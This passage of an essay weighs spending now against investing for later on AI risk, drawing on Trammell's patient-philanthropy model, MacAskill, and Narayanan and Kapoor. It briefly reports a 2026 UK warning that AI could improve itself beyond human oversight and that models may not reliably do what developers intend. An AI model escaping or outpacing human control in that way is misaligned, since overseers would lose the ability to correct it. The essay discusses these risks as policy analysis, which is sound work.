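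Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't imply safety. But he also says that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. That figure comes from dividing probability equally between two options, true and false, and he rejects dividing probability equally among the items on a list. Ignorance by itself doesn't support 50 percent any better than 1 percent, so his estimate at the time, a 33 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, has to rest on specific arguments about AI.

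Garfinkel later observed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risks tend to be most concerned about those that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a risk might reasonably give it a probability of around 10 percent. If nobody can then analyse the risk well, they have no reason to revise that figure. A high estimate may therefore partly reflect a lack of analysis, though that wouldn't show that the danger was small.

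Cowen also doesn't keep to his agnosticism. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is a long-term forecast. He says anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press, but they would be choosing with five centuries of hindsight. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of developing AI quickly, nobody can foresee those of slowing it down either. Complete agnosticism would give no reason to prefer one to the other, and people would have to decide based on nearer-term effects. Cowen concedes that people can predict these, though imperfectly, and he has even funded some work on aligning AI with human aims.

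### Forecasting years instead of centuries

This concession leads to the best reply to all the doubts about foresight, which is that preventing extinction has a very long effect but requires only a short forecast. Someone trying to stop an engineered pandemic from killing everyone in the next few years has to know how such a pathogen could spread and whether a given precaution would work. They don't have to know what technology or politics will be like in 2500, because extinction would be permanent. People in 1970 hadn't heard of nuclear winter, but they knew enough to want to prevent a nuclear war.

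In such cases mistakes also often do little harm. If the danger turns out not to exist, people have usually wasted only some money and effort, so their influence is closer to the first column of the table than to the second. Arkhipov's choice was of this kind. If the Americans had really been attacking, his caution might have lost the submarine, but firing the torpedo by mistake could have started a nuclear war.

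The reply assumes that the future would be good on balance, since otherwise preventing extinction would do no good in the long run. This doesn't require a detailed forecast, but someone who expected more misery than happiness would reach a different conclusion. Applying the reply to smaller catastrophes also requires showing that the damage would last. A disaster can be terrible for the people living through it and still make little difference centuries later, as Garfinkel says of middling wars.

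Precautions can also have long-run effects. A world government with the power to inspect every laboratory might prevent pandemics, but it might also use that power to stay in office for centuries. Anyone proposing such a government would need to forecast how later rulers would behave, which is the kind of forecast the reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

| Action | What someone has to foresee | Does the reply apply? |
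|---|---|---|
| Stopping a mistaken nuclear launch | The next few hours | Yes |
| Making a dangerous AI system safe before its release | The next few years | Yes, if the work has few side effects |
| Preventing a war of middling size | The next few years, and whether the damage would last | Partly |
| Creating a world government to inspect laboratories | How it would use its power over centuries | No |
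| Spreading values meant to guide the far future | Which values will last, and whether they will still be good | No |

Forecasting a few years ahead is also easy only while change continues at roughly its present pace. Under the earlier example's assumptions, someone acting on a ten-year forecast today would be right about 90 percent of the time, because fewer than half of such periods would contain an unforeseen development. If everything happened ten times as fast, ten years would contain about four such developments, accuracy would fall to about 56 percent, and the expected good would drop from 0.8 units to 0.13. The reply is therefore much stronger for people living before an acceleration than during one.

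People can also start working to end an existing wrong without a long-range forecast. But the abolitionists owed much of their lasting effect to Napoleon's defeat, which they couldn't have foreseen in 1787, when he was an eighteen-year-old junior artillery officer. According to Brown, their movement became an international force only after 1815, when that defeat had left Britain powerful enough to push other countries into giving up the slave trade.

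## What follows for how soon to act on AI risk

Someone with money to spend on AI risk could invest it instead and leave the decision to people who will know more, as MacAskill's inductive argument recommends. The economist Philip Trammell, whose model MacAskill used to define influence, has made the most detailed case for waiting. When we use his model to estimate how much urgency follows from living in a time of fast growth, we find very little.

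### Spending now or investing for later

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) begin with $1,000 invested in the stock market. At 5 percent a year after inflation, it would grow to about $4,300 in 30 years and $17 million in 200. Spending a dollar today is therefore better than waiting only if it does more than 4.3 times as much good as a dollar spent in 30 years, or more than 17,000 times as much as a dollar spent in 200.

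Doing good also tends to get more expensive as people get richer, because a given sum then makes less difference to them. Trammell expects savings to grow faster than this cost because most people are impatient. Suppose the cost of helping someone rises by 2 percent a year, but people will save a dollar today only if they get $1.05 back next year. Two of the five cents of interest offset the higher cost, and the other three compensate savers for their impatience. A donor who cares equally about all years can gain those three cents by saving the dollar and donating a year later.

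The money also has to survive and stay with people who share the donor's aims. Trammell looked briefly at institutions from the past thousand years that were meant to last and had fairly clear values. He estimated, very tentatively, that each had about a 0.5 percent chance per year of losing its money or drifting from its purpose. Some medieval religious orders, for example, began with vows of poverty but had palaces two hundred years later.

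The table shows what a dollar becomes at 5 percent, then allows for this risk, and then for the rising cost of doing good.

| Years of waiting | Value of $1 | After a 0.5 percent yearly risk of loss or drift | After costs also rise 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 132 | 80 | 11 |
| 200 | 17,300 | 6,300 | 120 |

Someone choosing between spending now and spending in 30 years should therefore spend now if today's opportunities are a little over twice as good as later ones, for reasons other than being cheaper. That isn't a demanding condition for anyone who thinks the most important decisions about AI will come within 30 years. To justify spending now rather than in 200 years, today's opportunities would have to be about 120 times as good.

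Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion now to poor people, who then invest it themselves at 7 percent. If waiting is better, the recipients can choose to wait, and if they would rather spend the money, a donor should hesitate to overrule them. This is a reasonable objection to patient philanthropy when the aim is to help particular people alive today. It matters less for AI risk, because many of the people affected haven't been born and can't choose for themselves.

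*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that, under standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. But Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if transformative AI is coming soon, there is "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". He had in mind people who expected it within about a decade. If it is further off, he finds the case for spending now ambiguous, because an even better opportunity might come up in the meantime.

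### How much urgency the growth rate adds

The comparisons so far apply to a small donor, whose spending hardly affects which opportunities are left. When all patient donors spend more at once, they use up the best projects. Trammell's rule for this case assumes that each doubling of yearly spending adds the same amount of good, and that no year is a better time to spend than any other. Donors should then spend a fraction of their assets each year equal to the yearly chance that the rest will become useless through loss, drift or extinction. If that chance is 1 percent, they should spend 1 percent and invest the rest. The rate of return doesn't matter, because a higher return gives later donors more dollars but makes each dollar proportionally less useful.

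The rule turns beliefs about a closing window into a spending rate. Suppose money can do no more good once the window closes. The table adds the yearly chance of the window closing to Trammell's 0.5 percent for loss and drift.

| What closes the window | Chance per year | Share of assets to spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 percent |
| The end of fast growth, at some unknown time in the next 10,000 years | 0.01 percent | 0.51 percent |
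| Transformative AI, with an even chance by 2060 (Karnofsky's forecast in 2021) | 1.8 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Transformative AI, with an even chance within ten years | 6.9 percent | 7.4 percent |
| Transformative AI, with an even chance within five years | 13.9 percent | 14.4 percent |

Knowing that fast growth has to end raises the spending rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point, while a forecast that transformative AI will probably arrive within five years raises it almost thirtyfold. Even if the growth argument were a hundred times stronger than the table assumes, it would affect the spending rate less than Karnofsky's fairly distant date for transformative AI.

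The rule leaves out the possibility that some years are better for spending than others, which could justify spending faster if present opportunities were unusually good. But fast growth gives little reason to spend now rather than in 2150, because the growth rate doesn't favour this century over the others in the growth era.

A high risk of disaster doesn't by itself make spending urgent. Robert Wiblin, one of Trammell's interviewers, imagined rays from space that had a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, with no possible defence. Under the rule, donors would then spend one percentage point more of their assets each year on whatever else they cared about. Trammell thinks a high risk feels more urgent than this because people assume they could reduce it. The case for urgent work on AI therefore needs evidence that the work could succeed as well as evidence of danger.

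### Rapid AI progress in an ordinary economy

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That figure alone would give an economist no reason to suspect anything unusual.

In the same month, Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, wrote to the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports one of the letter's examples, that OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. AI was also having effects outside laboratories. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks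 in November than in the previous six months combined.

Both pictures can be accurate, because AI research makes up a tiny part of the economy. If an industry that produced a thousandth of all output doubled its productivity in a year, that would add only 0.1 percentage points to national productivity growth. Output figures are also a poor measure of some of the abilities that worry people most, such as breaking into a power station, which would not add to output.

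Ordinary growth is only weak evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to transformative AI within five years. They think normal productivity growth this year is 90 percent likely if it is that close and 97 percent likely if it isn't. If growth turns out normal, the Bayes factor is about 0.93, and their estimate should fall from 30 percent to about 28 percent.

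The growth rate is equally weak evidence in the other direction. If a country had today's AI systems but its economy hadn't grown for a century, its citizens would have nearly as much reason to worry about controlling those systems as people do now. In a country where the economy grew by 3 percent a year but nobody had ever done AI research, citizens would have the growth argument and almost nothing else, so their situation would be close to the second row of the table.

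Some economic figures could eventually be more informative. In developed countries, owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 percent of national income, and workers the rest. If machines could do all work, the owners' share would approach 100 percent. *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Forethought's interview with Trammell, covers, among other topics, how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without human labour. But such measures would probably change only after automation had spread widely, which may be too late for a warning.

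### If the effects take decades

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) would find the productivity figures unsurprising. *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which it counts as normal technologies even though both transformed the world, and it rejects treating AI as something like a separate species. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Resilience here means the ability to absorb many kinds of shock, including ones nobody has predicted.

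This advice requires little foresight, because hospitals that can keep working through a cyber-attack are useful whether a criminal, a government or a runaway AI system is behind it. The advice also doesn't depend on the window being short. According to oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

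Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is most convincing for hospitals, schools and other institutions that adopt new tools slowly, and least convincing for AI companies, which can start using a new model the day they finish training it. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance very quickly while most of the economy is still learning to use older systems. The institute suggests in its letter that this speedup has begun, but calls it "highly uncertain" how far it will go. A donor who thinks it will go far can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the labour market and still expect to have little time to act.

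oliviahelens makes a similar concession. She thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the question she cares about is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, and she thinks it might.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also criticised some of their own converts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. They found this strange, and asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product changed their minds. The same question applies to anyone who is convinced by one impressive release that time to act is running out.

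The philosopher David Thorstad criticises longtermist urgency on different grounds. He doubts that AI would quickly improve itself into superintelligence, and he argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that believing in very high risk can weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose humanity has a one in six chance of dying out in every century, forever. It can then expect to survive five more centuries, and removing this century's risk completely would raise that to six. If the risk instead disappeared after this century and humanity then lasted ten million centuries, removing this century's risk would add about 1.7 million centuries in expectation.

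This is a strong objection to anyone who argues for urgency from the size of the danger alone, because they also have to show that the danger will pass. People who expect advanced AI to settle things permanently can answer that a civilisation that got through the transition safely might face little risk afterwards, but this depends on an uncertain forecast of lock-in. Even on Thorstad's assumptions, saving everyone alive from a one in six chance of death would still be excellent, though not astronomically valuable.

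### A prime minister on the closing window

On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), quotes him as saying that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

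- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham argued directly that the time to act on AI is limited, saying all the advice he had received was that "in this period, the decisive decisions will need to be taken". He also read out the AI Security Institute's view that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said it believed this but was still highly uncertain. It also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global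 action* (2026).

Burnham's argument depends on how fast AI develops compared with how fast people learn to control it, not on the growth of world output. If both were ten times slower, AI capability would still get ahead of control, only later. Rapid progress would be much less alarming if control improved faster than capability. This comparison is more relevant to influence than the growth rate is, and people can study it directly by testing models and safety methods.

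His argument relies on the three assumptions that the growth argument leaves out. He assumes openness, in that governments can still decide how companies develop AI, and persistence, in that humans might not be able to regain control after the tipping point. He also assumes enough foresight to know that the four aims would help, which is a fairly modest assumption. Independent checks and incident reports should be useful even if the tipping point is decades away or never comes, so they are a better choice under uncertainty than measures that work only if his forecast is right.

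The principle that humans must "always" keep control would have to last much longer. Future governments would need to honour it for as long as AI exists, through wars and changes of regime. But an agreement that held for only ten years could still be valuable if those were the dangerous years. The plan also depends on the opportunity to act lasting until at least 2027, when Britain hopes to reach the agreement.

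Public spending may affect what patient donors should do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) models patient and impatient funders who support the same cause. In the simplest cases, only the impatient funders pay early on, and only the patient ones pay later. Trammell gave similar advice about COVID, because he expected governments and impatient philanthropists to fund the response to a threat that would do most of its damage within a few years. Britain's latest budget includes another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A patient donor might therefore look for work whose benefits come too late or too far away to interest a government.

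### Saving for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill expects AI to transform the world soon, but he doesn't think donors should spend their money now, even if Burnham is right about the decisive decisions. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss why a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10- to 100-fold. They don't see the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline for giving, and they discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, rather than before it.

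MacAskill's advice has changed less than his forecasts. He still recommends passing resources on to later people, as he did in 2020, but the wait has shrunk from centuries to a few years.

Fast growth could make even a short wait very profitable, since ten years of 30 percent annual returns would multiply savings about 14-fold. If a dollar could do as much good afterwards as it can today, waiting would be better as long as money had more than about a 7 percent chance of still being useful. But when people compete for control of something, a donor's share of total wealth matters more than the amount. If the economy grew by 25 percent a year over those ten years, the donor's share would rise only about 1.5-fold, and money would need a 68 percent chance of still being useful to justify waiting.

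In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell explains how a saver's share might keep rising. Today capital needs workers, so a third hammer is worth less than the first two to someone with only two hands. As people accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Once machines can do all the work, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. The owners who spend the smallest fraction of their income then own a growing share of the economy. Owners would get the 25 percent growth in the example if they earned 30 percent and spent a sixth of it, while the donor spent nothing. Trammell doesn't say when full automation will arrive, but without strong redistribution he expects almost everything to end up with those who are wealthiest at that point, or their heirs, and especially with those among them who save most.

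That would be a strong reason to hold capital on the day of full automation. But Trammell also thinks a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and such a tax might take most of a patient donor's fund. A government that had locked in its own power might also confiscate the money. Saving for the period after the transition is therefore a bet that property rights will survive it, though much else may not.

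*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives another reason money might become more useful. Outstanding work is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded, and it had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. If AI systems could match the most talented people, anyone with enough money could buy work of that quality.

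The falling cost of AI may be the best argument for research funders to wait a few years. If the cost of running a model of a given ability kept falling tenfold a year, as it was in early 2025, money invested at a 30 percent annual return would buy about 170 times as much AI labour after two years. But a donor who spent it on safety research would be relying on AI systems to help make AI safe. According to the institute's letter, as Faisal quotes it, nobody yet has a way to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers want. Some safety work therefore has to be done before anyone can trust AI systems with the rest.

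People disagree about how much to spend before the intelligence explosion. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, reports that MacAskill's draft would have a large donor give away about 5 percent of their current budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30 to 50 percent instead. Over about three and a half years, Trammell's rule would produce MacAskill's figure if the chance of money becoming useless were about 1.5 percent a year, and Manifund's if it were between 10 and 20 percent. But the rule treats all years as equally good for spending, whereas MacAskill's figure is low because he thinks the best years are coming soon.

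Manifund's main reply is that charitable funding will grow faster than investments in AI. Future donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own shares in AI, so they will get rich at the same time as the patient donor. Suppose the patient donor's savings grow tenfold while total funding grows twentyfold. If each doubling of total spending adds the same amount of good, a dollar will do a twentieth as much good as before, and the donor will achieve half as much by waiting as by giving now. This seems a serious problem for MacAskill's advice, unless the newly rich donors have very different priorities.

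Some useful projects also can't be rushed. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, one person mentions growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. They want this done well before human-level AI because they expect the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around that time. Another commenter thinks waiting makes more sense for people who mainly want the best possible future than for those who want to prevent extinction, because the first group may see better how to steer events once the intelligence explosion has begun.

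*Donating 80% while it still counts* describes a couple who decided not to wait. They had given away half since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on their savings to give 81 percent. They believe this is a "critical window" for preventing a disaster with very powerful AI. They also expect people who have made money from AI to start giving soon, and they want organisations to be ready to spend that money well. This is a good answer to MacAskill, because money that arrives during an explosion will achieve little if nobody has built organisations that can use it.

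### Comparing four ways to act

Direct safety work, such as testing models and finding ways to control them, needs only short-range forecasts and is most valuable when the systems it is meant for are a few years away. Much of it will be wasted if the systems that matter most work very differently from today's. People can reduce that waste by working on problems that current systems have, since they can then check whether their solutions work.

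Building capacity and knowledge means training people, setting up organisations and finding out which dangers are real. Trammell counts some of this as investment, because it turns resources today into more resources later. But he warns that a movement's new recruits may spend everything at once, and that many of them would have done similar work anyway. He also says that research is worth doing early only if its results could change early decisions. By that standard, research on when transformative AI will arrive should come before almost everything else, since the spending rates in the table range from about 2 to 14 percent depending on the arrival date.

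Slowing development could give the other kinds of work time to succeed. If making a system safe takes ten years and companies will build it in seven, a three-year delay could do more good than any amount of money that arrives in year eight. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in the British parliamentary magazine The House, goes further than a delay and calls for a worldwide ban. That would need many rival governments to agree and keep their word. A partial ban might let less careful developers catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a ban gives up real benefits to prevent something that may never happen.

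Investing for later requires the least knowledge about AI but the most confidence in institutions. The donor doesn't have to know which safety methods will work, but the fund has to keep its money and its aims, and someone has to notice when the right time to spend it comes. If that time lasts only a few months, a committee of trustees could easily miss it.

| Action | What must still be open | What has to last | What someone has to foresee |
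|---|---|---|---|
| Direct safety work | How safely developers build the next systems | The methods, or the benefit of avoiding a permanent disaster | The dangers of the next few years |
| Building capacity and knowledge | Some later decision that skilled people can affect | The skills and aims of those people until then | Roughly which skills will matter |
| Slowing development | Whether companies and governments will accept delay | The delay, until people have used the extra time | That more time would do more good than harm |
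| Investing for later | Some later decision that money can affect | The fund, its aims and its right to its property | That later opportunities will be better, and when to use them |

Success with one of these actions can change the value of the others. If governments slowed AI enough that transformative AI had an even chance of arriving within ten years instead of five, the share of assets that donors should spend each year under Trammell's rule would fall by roughly half, from 14.4 to 7.4 percent. The donors with the most reason to spend quickly on slowing AI would therefore have more reason to save their remaining money if they succeeded.
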